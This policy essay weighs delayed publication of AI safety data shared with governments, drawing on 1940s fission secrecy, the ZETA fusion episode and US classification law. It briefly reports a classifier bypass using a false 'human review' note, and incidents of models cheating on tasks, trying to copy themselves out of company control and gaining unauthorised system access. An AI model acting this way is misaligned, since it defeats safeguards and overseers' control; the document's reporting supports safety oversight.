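# Sharing sensitive AI model data with governments and publishing it later

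## What developers share with governments, and why publication is delayed

Safety-critical model data is technical information about an AI model that bears on serious harm, such as the results of tests for dangerous skills, known ways past the model's safeguards, and records of incidents. The few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, hold most of it. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Governments want the data to judge risk, and several companies now give some of it to government testers in the United States and Britain. Publishing the same material immediately could help attackers or competitors. Deferred publication is a compromise that withholds the information now and provides for its release at a later date, after a stated event, or on review.

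Officials cannot get this information by watching the market. In 2023 Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, warned that the British government could not foresee advances in AI and that public information was becoming scarcer. OpenAI, for example, declined to disclose details of GPT-4's design or the computing power used to train it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without mandatory reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. It also concedes that test scores are hard to translate into levels of risk, which is one reason governments ask for more than scores.

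### The kinds of data

Test results are the most familiar kind of sensitive data that developers share with governments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, argues that governments need thorough results to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough, and to gain time to prepare for the next model. A headline score is of almost no use to an attacker, but a result that singles out one model as good at harmful biology and badly protected shows the attacker which model to pick. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore recommends in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) that developers generally publish high-level findings but hold back any that point to an exploitable weakness until they have fixed it.

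A developer that knew the test questions could misuse them by training its model to score well or look harmless. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, cited the risk of manipulation as its reason for keeping the details of its methods confidential. Some questions also contain hazardous knowledge. But other evaluators still need the questions, as do outside scientists who want to know whether a test measures anything. The Forum's compromise is to publish one sample question with the dangerous detail removed, such as the name of the virus.

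Developers also share model versions with reduced safeguards. A public model refuses many dangerous requests, so asking it about weapons reveals little about what it knows. In the United States, models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirmed that developers frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of defence. An unprotected version would comply with harmful requests from anyone who obtained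 it, and the developer could not patch a stolen copy. Only the testers need the model itself, since their findings are enough for everyone else.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Government testers found, for example, that a false note claiming human review could get past Anthropic's early classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic patched that flaw before describing it publicly. It also gave the testers material that it did not publish in full: the design of its safeguards, its list of known weaknesses, its detailed content rules and live scores from the classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tooling and safeguard details. Criminals could use a working jailbreak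 the day it is published, but other developers need to hear of it almost as fast because their models may share the flaw.

Incident records describe what happened when a model, or somebody using one, did something harmful or unauthorised. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: flagrant cheating on tasks and attempts by a model to copy itself out of the company's control. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A full record of such a case may show an attacker which method worked and against whom. Regulators need these records to judge how often incidents happen and how serious they are, and other developers need them to check their own systems.

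Security details cover the guards, staff vetting and computer defences around a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Spies and thieves could use these details to plan an attack, but national cyber agencies need them to help with the defence. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that a company state publicly that its security is sufficient, and give only trusted actors, such as its home government, the specific measures and its rating on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

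Competitors are the most likely to misuse facts about unreleased models. A rival that knew a model's training dates, computing power and expected abilities could estimate costs and reschedule its own launch. Charnock and colleagues add that news of a company shifting its computing towards internal AI research could push others into a race. Governments need the same facts to prepare cyber defences and schedule testing. Belfield points out that schools and job centres could use some of them too.

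### Three reasons for withholding

A company may withhold data to prevent someone from using it to do harm, to protect a trade secret, or to avoid embarrassment. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

Delay can make sense in the first two cases because the harm from publishing often falls with time, as when the developer patches a jailbreak or launches a product whose release date was secret. Waiting does not reduce embarrassment in the same way, because the damage comes from readers learning something true about the company's conduct. Those readers include customers, regulators and legislators who could act on it, so delay only postpones the correction. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug Vioxx, whose maker, Merck, obscured worrying data for five years before the drug left the market,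 while many patients ran a substantial cardiovascular risk.

There is a decent argument for confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely, and that reviewers who promise confidentiality may get franker answers. Mulani and Whittlestone feared that reporting to government might lead a laboratory to skip a test that could turn up bad news. They suggest assurances about how officials may use the information, and possibly protection from liability. These concerns support limiting what a regulator can do with a company's admissions. They are a much weaker reason to keep the admissions from the public, and they don't establish when the secrecy should end.

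The three reasons can apply to the same document. A report on how testers got past a filter could guide an attacker, inform a rival and make the company look careless. The reasons for withholding training data are even harder to separate. Companies call their datasets commercially sensitive, but Belfield mentions the allegation that openness would also reveal copyrighted material and give evidence to people suing them. Someone who has read the omitted passage therefore needs to check the company's reason for leaving it out. McCaslin and colleagues propose such a check, in which the developer leaves hazardous details out of its public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement in the report.

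### What keeps shared data secret

Four instruments do most of the work, and they differ in whom they bind.

- **Contract.** The usual form is a non-disclosure agreement, in which the recipient promises not to pass information on. A contract can also restrict use. Under an agreement of March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive from one another only for listed safety and security purposes. But a contract binds only its parties, and an agency's promise does not by itself defeat a request under FOIA, the United States Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records subject to nine exemptions (one of them covers confidential business information).
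- **Statute.** A legislature can forbid officials to disclose a company's filing, or place the filing outside public-records law. This binds people who never signed anything, and the company and the agency cannot waive it between themselves unless the law lets them.
- **Classification.** A government formally marks information as secret on national security grounds, with penalties for disclosure. NIST states that CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments. Classification is the heaviest of the instruments, and it can shut out the developer's own staff if they lack clearance.
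- **Redaction.** Someone removes passages from a document before its release. The public gets the remainder straight away, which none of the other instruments provides, but has to trust whoever chose the cuts.

### What ends the secrecy

A release trigger is the date, event, review or court order that ends the withholding. A set date doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, but it may arrive while the material is still dangerous. An event, such as a patch or a model launch, is more closely tied to the danger, but it may never happen, because companies shelve some models and some flaws are hard to fix. In a review, an official or panel rereads the material and decides whether to release it, which takes staff, time and motivation. A court order requires an outsider who knows enough to ask for the record and can afford to sue.

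The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers include two of these triggers. The scheme sorts details of biological tests into three tiers: those suitable for the public, those for trusted networks (government agencies, other developers and selected researchers), and those disclosed privately only to parties responsible for guarding against the risk. Specific model vulnerabilities belong to the private tier. The Forum would allow developers to share them more widely once the flaw is patched, or after a preset time, such as 12 months. It would not require them to do so, and the wider audience may not include the public. Charnock and colleagues come closer to proposing delayed publication. They suggest that auditors and regulators first receive information about how an internal model relates to a company's released ones, and that the public receive it after "a short delay", whose length they do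 not specify.

The Forum's private tier also includes specific training data and private test sets, and the Forum proposes no trigger for publishing them. This amounts to permanent secrecy, which may well be right for some material, since nobody can patch the biology that a dangerous protocol exploits. But an arrangement that names no date, event or reviewer rules publication out or leaves it to the holder's discretion, rather than delaying it, and only a court order could then force it.

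### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The best-known promise to share such data with governments also sets no timetable. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). Under commitment VII, companies provide public transparency about how they assess and manage risk, except where this would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (full text in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Even then, they should share the fuller details with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate".

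The two exceptions match the first two reasons for withholding, and neither covers embarrassment. A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered, so the home government of Zhipu.ai, one of the signatories, is China's. Britain is not an American company's home government, so an American company that gives British testers access to its models relies on the looser phrase "trusted actors".

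Belfield lists eight kinds of information that the clause might require a company to share before it starts training a model. For training dates, computing power, datasets and expected capabilities, he concludes that somebody must weigh the commercial cost of disclosure against the public benefit. He is firmer about two others. He says the public should get only as much detail about security measures as it needs for reassurance, and he notes that companies publish the names of their evaluators afterwards anyway. The clause sets no standard for the weighing and assigns it to nobody, so in practice the company decides. It also doesn't provide for later release, so details shared with a government under commitment VII can stay unpublished indefinitely.

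Companies' own policies can be just as loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one framework in which the developer "aims" to share relevant information with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The developer decides what to send. The assessment gave the framework 50% for sharing its test results.

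### Information sharing and incident reporting

Commitment VII concerns voluntary information sharing, which people often confuse with the duty to report incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief of May 2026, separates the two. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. For example, a developer might brief an agency on early findings from its own attacks on a model, and may learn something in return. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a set definition, and the company then reports it to an authority, generally because a law or an order requires it. The Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing.

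It also warns that companies will disclose less if joining a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. The Forum represents the firms that would have that duty (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), so it has a stake in the issue, but its warning is consistent with Mulani and Whittlestone's concern about skipped tests.

A legislature can also set a release rule more easily for a report than for a continuing exchange. A report has a date, a sender and a subject, while an exchange has no obvious point at which to release the material. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* of February 2026 reports that members have swapped collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws under their agreement. It also announces plans to share tools too sensitive for public release. In May the Forum was still exploring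 how to bring governments into the exchange. Neither the February document nor the May one provides for publishing the exchanged material later.

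## Nuclear research withheld by agreement, 1940 to 1958

In 1940 American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission from their journals, and the man who organised the scheme expected to publish them eventually. The journal *Physical Review* printed many of them in 1946. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, in uranium in Berlin in December 1938. If each split released enough neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus) to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb.

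### The attempt that failed in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep chain-reaction results away from Germany. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed his campaign from letters and telegrams. At the end of March 1939, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, the leading one in France. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The date a journal received a paper would show who had made a discovery first.

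Leading British physicists agreed, and so did the Americans whom Szilard's circle approached. John Tate also joined. As editor of *Physical Review*, he handled nearly every important American physics paper. Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. His group also needed to publish first to attract money for work on nuclear power, and a news agency's garbled report had led the French to think that the Americans had already announced the main result. The official American history of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), instead attributes the refusal to a letter that one American sent to *Physical Review* before all his colleagues had joined the pact.

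On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French group's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The pact failed because this one group was outside it. Physicists in Germany wrote to two government departments about the paper, and one in Britain warned his government. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries.

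### The Breit committee

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American scientists mostly continued. In February 1940, Szilard asked *Physical Review* to delay printing one of his papers until further notice. Its calculations showed that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He wanted the government to organise a broader effort to withhold research. At a meeting of the official uranium committee that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

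Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Some of those present were sceptical. Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made a new element, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They had not noticed that this was the first step towards making material for a bomb, but other physicists had, and protests came from as far away as Britain.

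The council's Reference Committee, under the Princeton mathematician Luther Eisenhart, covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its uranium subcommittee. In a telephone interview with Weart, *Gregory Breit* (1975), he recalled that the subcommittee's official subject was the literature on isotopes, because he did not want to mention uranium. He also recalled writing to physicists who had no official clearance but whom he trusted. Szilard had devised most of the scheme, but Breit recalled leaving him off the subcommittee because some people were prejudiced against him.

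An editor who had doubts about a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the subcommittee members, who commented on whether it should be published, and then told the editor the outcome. They cleared some papers as harmless. The rest went only to a limited number of people working in the field. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, as a book or in another form, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. He set no publication date and named nobody to decide when it would be safe to publish.

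The procedure was mostly the work of physicists acting without the government. Weart describes it as entirely so, but Smyth lists Lyman Briggs, who ran the federal Bureau of Standards and chaired the official uranium committee, among the subcommittee's members. No statute or contract bound anyone to comply. The procedure worked partly because a few editors controlled the outlets and partly because the war had changed minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. War work soon absorbed most American physicists, and the committee received almost no more papers.

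The best evidence that withholding made a difference comes from a measurement made just before the committee existed. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, sided with Szilard. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. They would probably have caught the mistake if the American figure had been in print. Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

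The secrecy also misled Britain, an ally. French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to deuterium too, and the British followed them in considering carbon an unlikely choice.

### The plutonium papers and their authors' credit

Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley took up the search for the next element after neptunium when McMillan left to work on radar. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Seaborg said the group first bombarded uranium with deuterons (the nuclei of deuterium) on 14 December 1940. The group suspected that the product was element 94, later named plutonium. Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues first reported the result in *Radioactive Element 94 from Deuterons on Uranium*, which *Physical Review* received on 28 January 1941. The group obtained chemical proof on the night of 23 February and reported it in a second letter to the journal in March.

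Ball (2004), in *Out in the open*, counts three such papers, all submitted in early 1941 and printed in April 1946. A footnote says the authors had "voluntarily withheld" the work until the end of the war. The papers were released when an editor decided to print them, months after the war ended in the summer of 1945, although the footnote implies that the end of the war was itself the trigger.

APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) draws on letters in the files of the American Physical Society, which publishes the journal. On 5 March 1946 Tate wrote to the society's president, Edward Condon, that he was sending 18 withheld letters and articles to the printer. He expected some criticism and offered Condon the chance to stop him. Condon replied three weeks later. He agreed that more delay would serve no purpose and would interfere with research, but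 he wanted every possible check made first because of the country's "spy scare hysteria". He suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as chairman of the bomb project's declassification committee.

When Tate wrote to Tolman on 29 March, he thought it was a little late to stop the shorter papers. He said that the authors had all agreed to publication and that, in his judgment, the papers contained nothing the official history had not already indicated. Tolman replied on 4 April that the papers belonged to their authors, and that neither the authors nor the editor had any legal duty to consult anyone. He added that a paper might still breach the Espionage Act, so a prudent editor would seek advice from John Ruhoff, who was leading the declassification work. Tolman guessed that officials would clear most of the material, though a few items might need to come out. The journal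 stamped his letter as received on 8 April. No record shows whether Tate contacted Ruhoff, and the issue came out that month.

Later in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made information about nuclear weapons secret automatically, whoever produced it. After that, Tolman's view that a paper was its author's property would have been much harder to act on. Breit's promise had depended on who was in charge when it was time to keep it, and on the law not changing.

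The preserved dates put the group's priority on the public record, together with the order of events, from suspicion in January to proof in March. A reader in 1946 could see that the work was five years old and that its authors had chosen to withhold it. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their discoveries in this field, but the evidence that the dates helped them win it is thin. The government had described plutonium publicly in August 1945, and nobody seems to have contested who found it, so the dates were never needed to settle a dispute. Arthur Wahl and Joseph Kennedy, whose names are on the same papers, did not share the prize.

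A date also doesn't help a researcher while the paper is withheld. Szilard had raised this problem with Briggs, arguing that a physicist who had not yet made a name should not have to give up publication without compensation, perhaps an addition to salary from a special fund. Breit offered later recognition. Waiting for it was a smaller sacrifice for established scientists than for a graduate student such as Anderson, who had held back his doctoral thesis when it was already in proof.

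### What the silence revealed

People who follow a journal closely will notice when a subject disappears from it, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did in 1942. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by anything, and *Physical Review* had printed their report, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books. Flerov was a lieutenant in the Soviet forces when he came across recent foreign journals by chance and saw that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics, according to Scientific Russia's short article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume.

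Ball treats this as a serious failing of the policy, since fission was among the most active topics in physics by 1940 and an abrupt silence was bound to look suspicious. The censorship itself was also public. TIME magazine reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it now appeared monthly instead of twice a month.

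The effect of the silence is less clear. Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943. The Wilson Center's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the programme's director, attributes the decision to prodding from Soviet scientists and to intelligence reports on the Anglo-American project. The intelligence reports might well have been enough without Flerov. He could also infer only that a project existed from the missing papers. He could not learn the details worth hiding, namely that carbon made a good moderator and how to separate plutonium.

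Ball's second criticism is that plutonium hardly needed hiding. Once McMillan and Abelson had published on neptunium, the next element was an obvious thing to look for, and the bomb dropped on Hiroshima used uranium anyway. Weart sees it differently. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, which Weart calls, in effect, the recipe for the easiest route to a bomb. Turner withheld the paper at Szilard's request. The two views are partly compatible, because a discovery can be obvious to the few people thinking about it and publishing it can still save a rival a year. Even McMillan and Abelson had missed the implication of their result.

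Ball also points out that the plutonium papers contained nothing that would help defend against a nuclear weapon, whereas the genome of a dangerous virus helps people who make vaccines. Withholding the plutonium papers therefore did little harm. Withholding a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models does more harm.

### ZETA and the joint release of fusion research

Tate could release the 1946 papers after a few letters. By the 1950s Britain and the United States were both running secret programmes on controlled fusion, the joining of light nuclei to release energy. They agreed to coordinate what they published, so each had to take account of the other's timetable.

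ZETA, at the British atomic research centre at Harwell, was the largest fusion machine in the world. It passed a huge electric current through gas in a ring-shaped tube. The current's own magnetic field squeezed the gas and heated it. If deuterium became hot enough, its nuclei would fuse and give off neutrons. On 30 August 1957, about two weeks after the machine started up, it produced around a million neutrons in each pulse. The team used the gas's light to estimate its temperature at between one and five million degrees. At that temperature, fusion should have produced neutrons at a rate within a factor of two of the rate the team measured.

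Physicists already knew that neutrons could be mistaken for a sign that the gas was hot enough for fusion. An unstable current can create strong electric fields that drive a few particles into others at high speed, and those collisions release neutrons even though the gas as a whole is far too cold for fusion. American researchers had made this mistake earlier in the decade, and the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov had described the same experience in a talk at Harwell in 1956.

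The two governments had agreed in June 1957 to share their fusion data before a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in September 1958. The final terms, of 27 November, let each country's scientists visit the other's laboratories and called for a general public release in January 1958. But Lewis Strauss, who directed the American programme, wanted to withhold the data while his researchers checked their results. One of them, James Tuck, had argued that publishing anything would be premature until they were sure fusion was taking place.

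This was a sound scientific precaution, but it failed to keep the claim secret and only kept the evidence from the public. Hints appeared in newspapers from September, and in November a spokesman for Britain's Atomic Energy Authority said that the indications were that fusion had been achieved. On 26 November the leader of the House of Commons told members about the results and explained that the agreement with the Americans was delaying publication. British newspapers decided that Washington was stalling until its own machines caught up. In December Anthony Nutting, a former member of parliament, reported suspicions that the Americans feared a loss of prestige, though he preferred to blame excessive zeal about security. Nobody outside the two programmes could judge which explanation was right.

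*Nature* published the British and American results on 25 January 1958. The papers' conclusions about the source of the neutrons were cautious. At a press conference the day before, John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, was also cautious at first, but when reporters pressed him he said he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion. The Sunday newspapers announced that Britain had achieved fusion.

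Basil Rose, a physicist who worked in the same hangar as ZETA, settled the question in February and March. Fusion in a hot gas sends neutrons out evenly in all directions. Rose used a sensitive cloud chamber, a detector that shows particle tracks, and found that markedly more of ZETA's neutrons travelled in one direction than in others. When the team reversed the current, that direction reversed too. The current was accelerating particles, and the neutrons came from their collisions. Cockcroft published a retraction on 16 May, sixteen weeks after the announcement.

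### Did restricted review prolong the error?

The dates give the claim some support. Almost five months passed between the first burst of neutrons and publication, during which very few people could examine the data. Several outsiders who saw it quickly became suspicious. Lyman Spitzer, an American who visited Harwell after the November agreement, went home and calculated that ZETA's pulses were too short to heat the gas to the temperature claimed. In Moscow, Lev Artsimovich had the *Nature* article translated as soon as he could and rudely dismissed it. If Spitzer and Artsimovich had read the data in September, Cockcroft might have heard their objections before he met the press.

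However, the people with full access did not do the obvious test, which was to measure the direction of the neutrons. Cockcroft explained that ZETA gave too few neutrons for this, but Rose's detector could do it and was in the same building. The American visitors, including Spitzer, at first thought there was a "major probability" of fusion. Spitzer and his colleague Stirling Colgate then changed their minds, but the laboratories went ahead with the announcement anyway. The warning about false neutrons was not secret, since Kurchatov had given it in person at Harwell.

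So secrecy may have let the error stand for up to five months longer, but it does not explain why Harwell made it. The main cause was weak internal checking, and months of publicity contributed by making a modest announcement difficult. The delay was long enough for Rose's experiment, but nobody asked for it. Withholding a result to verify it is worthwhile only if somebody is assigned to try to prove it wrong.

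The joint secrecy had also protected little. The physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs had passed Britain's early fusion work to Moscow, and the Soviet programme was running into the same instabilities as the Western ones. Cockcroft had been pressing Washington since 1956 to declassify the field so that laboratories would stop repeating one another's failures. At Geneva in September 1958, the United States and Britain made their fusion research public, and Soviet scientists presented theirs.

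Openness allowed foreign scientists to check the field's next surprising claim in person. In 1968 Soviet researchers announced temperatures far above anyone else's in a machine called a tokamak. Spitzer was sceptical, and others feared another ZETA. Artsimovich invited a British team to Moscow with a laser instrument that measured temperature much more reliably. The team confirmed the Soviet figures in a paper published in November 1969. Harwell's scientists had developed the laser method on ZETA because of the earlier embarrassment.

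### The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958

The United States and Britain treated weapons information differently from fusion research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut Britain off from most of the American work it had shared in during the war. On 3 July 1958, two months before the Geneva conference, the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored the exchange.

Under Article II, each country gives the other the classified information that both judge necessary for purposes such as defence planning, training and assessing an enemy's capabilities. Before sharing information about weapon design, the country that holds it must also determine, after consultation, that sharing it is necessary to improve the other's ability to design and build weapons. The recipient may use the information only for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interest, unless they agree to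 allow civil uses.

The agreement applies what officials now call originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass on or publish information without the consent of its source. Either country may cooperate with other nations on defence, but it may not give them classified information received under the agreement until the supplying country confirms that its own legal requirements have been met. The supplying country may also specify which categories of people in the receiving country can see the material.

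Requiring consent for every document would be unworkable if the two countries disagreed about what was secret, so Article VIII commits them to agreed classification policies and continued consultation. American, British and Canadian officials had been meeting since 1947 to align their declassification guides, which specify which topics reviewers may release. With a common guide, reviewers in London and Washington should reach the same decision about the same paragraph, and neither country can easily loosen a rule alone.

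The 1958 agreement sets no date or event after which shared information becomes public. The 1957 fusion arrangement had named a month for release, and both governments met it despite Strauss's reluctance. A British official who wants to publish a document containing American weapons data must first get American consent, however old the document is. If allies exchanged AI test results on similar terms, either government could block publication.

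## How United States law keeps and opens classified records and secret patents

Most classified American records, unlike the weapons data exchanged with Britain, have a date when their classification expires. The rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), President Obama's instructions to federal agencies. A later president could replace the order without asking Congress, but it was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification. Congress has written separate statutes for nuclear weapons data and for patent applications, and neither sets a final date for release.

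### Who may classify information

An original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority may make one. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists 1,661 such officials at 19 agencies. They choose one of three levels based on the harm they expect a leak to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

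Employees who use classified information in a new document must carry over its marking. This is called derivative classification, and it accounts for nearly all classification decisions. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) cites 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in fiscal year 2017. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has published no government-wide count since then because the agencies' data was too poor, so nobody outside government can say how much the United States now classifies.

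An original decision to classify information has to meet four conditions. An authorised official must make it. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. The subject must fall within one of eight areas, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

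The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A company might want to withhold data to prevent harm, protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment, but under this rule only preventing harm can justify classification. The ban is hard to enforce because only people with access to a document can see that it is improperly marked. Employees with access can challenge a marking, but only one such challenge reached the government's appeals panel in fiscal 2024, and the panel upheld the classification.

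### When officials can classify a company's information

Because of the condition about ownership and control, officials cannot classify much of what AI developers know. If a company tests its own model with its own staff and money, no official can classify the results under the order, however dangerous they are. That changes if the company does the work under a government contract, if government testers produce the results, or if the company's document draws on classified information that an agency gave it. Under the Pentagon's similar security rules for contractors, information that a contractor develops independently is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified material or the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

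The order is harder to apply when a company voluntarily gives an agency a copy of its data. It defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access to information. The agency can regulate access to its own copy, but that does not obviously give it authority over the original on the company's computers. The company and the agency would need to settle this in an agreement before any data moved.

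The government can classify a test that it designs. It has classified the benchmark for choosing covered frontier models, which are those it judges to have advanced cyber capabilities (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

### From the first date to the 25-year rule

An official who classifies something must also set the date or event that will end its secrecy. If the official can't identify an earlier date or event, the default is ten years, but the official can choose up to 25 years if the information will stay sensitive for longer. Classification ends automatically when the date or event arrives. The identities of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can have later dates. Even so, the order adopts the principle that no information may remain classified indefinitely, as the Federation of American Scientists,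 a policy research group, noted when the order appeared.

Agencies do not always follow the rule about dates. In fiscal 2024 ISOO examined nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify and for how long. Eight had deficiencies, including one that did not properly specify dates or events for declassification. ISOO also checked 161 classified documents and found errors, including wrong durations, in 34 per cent of them.

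A second deadline applies to records of permanent historical value. They lose their classification on 31 December of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. A test report that an agency wrote and classified in 2026 would reach this deadline at the end of 2051, long after the model it described had become obsolete. The rule does not cover records without permanent historical value, which an agency may eventually destroy.

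The order allows nine exemptions from declassification at 25 years. Some cover information that would identify a human source, help somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, weaken American codes or expose current vulnerabilities in infrastructure. Another covers material that a statute or treaty protects. An agency needs the appeals panel's approval to use an exemption, and ISOO (2026) issued the current list of approved exemptions on 3 August. Most exempt records are declassified at 50 years. The main exceptions are records that would reveal human sources or key weapon designs. An agency needs the panel's special permission to keep anything classified beyond 75 years.

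In practice, the automatic rule requires a lot of work. Agencies read old files before the deadline to find exempt passages, and when a file contains another agency's information, they refer it to that agency. Harper describes the State Department approving documents for release and the CIA then overruling it. The National Archives cannot declassify other agencies' records, even those it holds, so it has to send them back. One referral may lead to several more.

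Federal agencies reviewed 87.2 million pages in fiscal 2015 and declassified 36.8 million, or 42 per cent, according to infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016). In fiscal 2024, agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees whose main duty was declassification, 390 of them on the automatic programme. The Pentagon alone has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. On 5 October 2026 Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered a pilot in which AI tools are due to start helping with classification within 180 days. Faster reading should help with the backlog, but it would not give the National Archives authority over another agency's secrets.

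Declassification removes only one barrier to release. If a declassified file contains a company's trade secrets, the government can still withhold them under FOIA's exemption for confidential business information.

### Review on request and the appeals panel

A member of the public can ask an agency to re-examine a particular classified document without waiting 25 years, through a procedure called mandatory declassification review. The requester must describe the document well enough for staff to find it, which is difficult for someone who does not know that it exists.

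When agencies review classified records on request, they often release at least part of them. According to infoDOCKET (2015), agencies reviewed 597,498 pages this way in fiscal 2014. They declassified 62 per cent in full and 32 per cent in part, and kept 6 per cent entirely secret. Requesters choose what to ask for, so these percentages cannot be applied to classified records in general.

A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Federal regulations (eCFR) also allow an appeal to the panel if the agency has not made an initial decision within a year or decided an internal appeal within 180 days. The panel has members from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the national security adviser's staff. The CIA can add a voting member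 for cases about its own information. Only the president can overturn the panel's decisions. Intelligence agencies could veto them under President Bush, but the 2009 order abolished that power.

The panel decided 14 such appeals in fiscal 2024, covering 33 documents. It declassified 20 in full and 6 in part, and upheld the agencies' refusals on the other 7. The agencies had therefore withheld too much in 26 documents, or 79 per cent. This is good evidence of excessive secrecy in those cases, but the sample is tiny, and LLRX's *Unlocking History* points out that the panel does not take appeals in the order they arrive.

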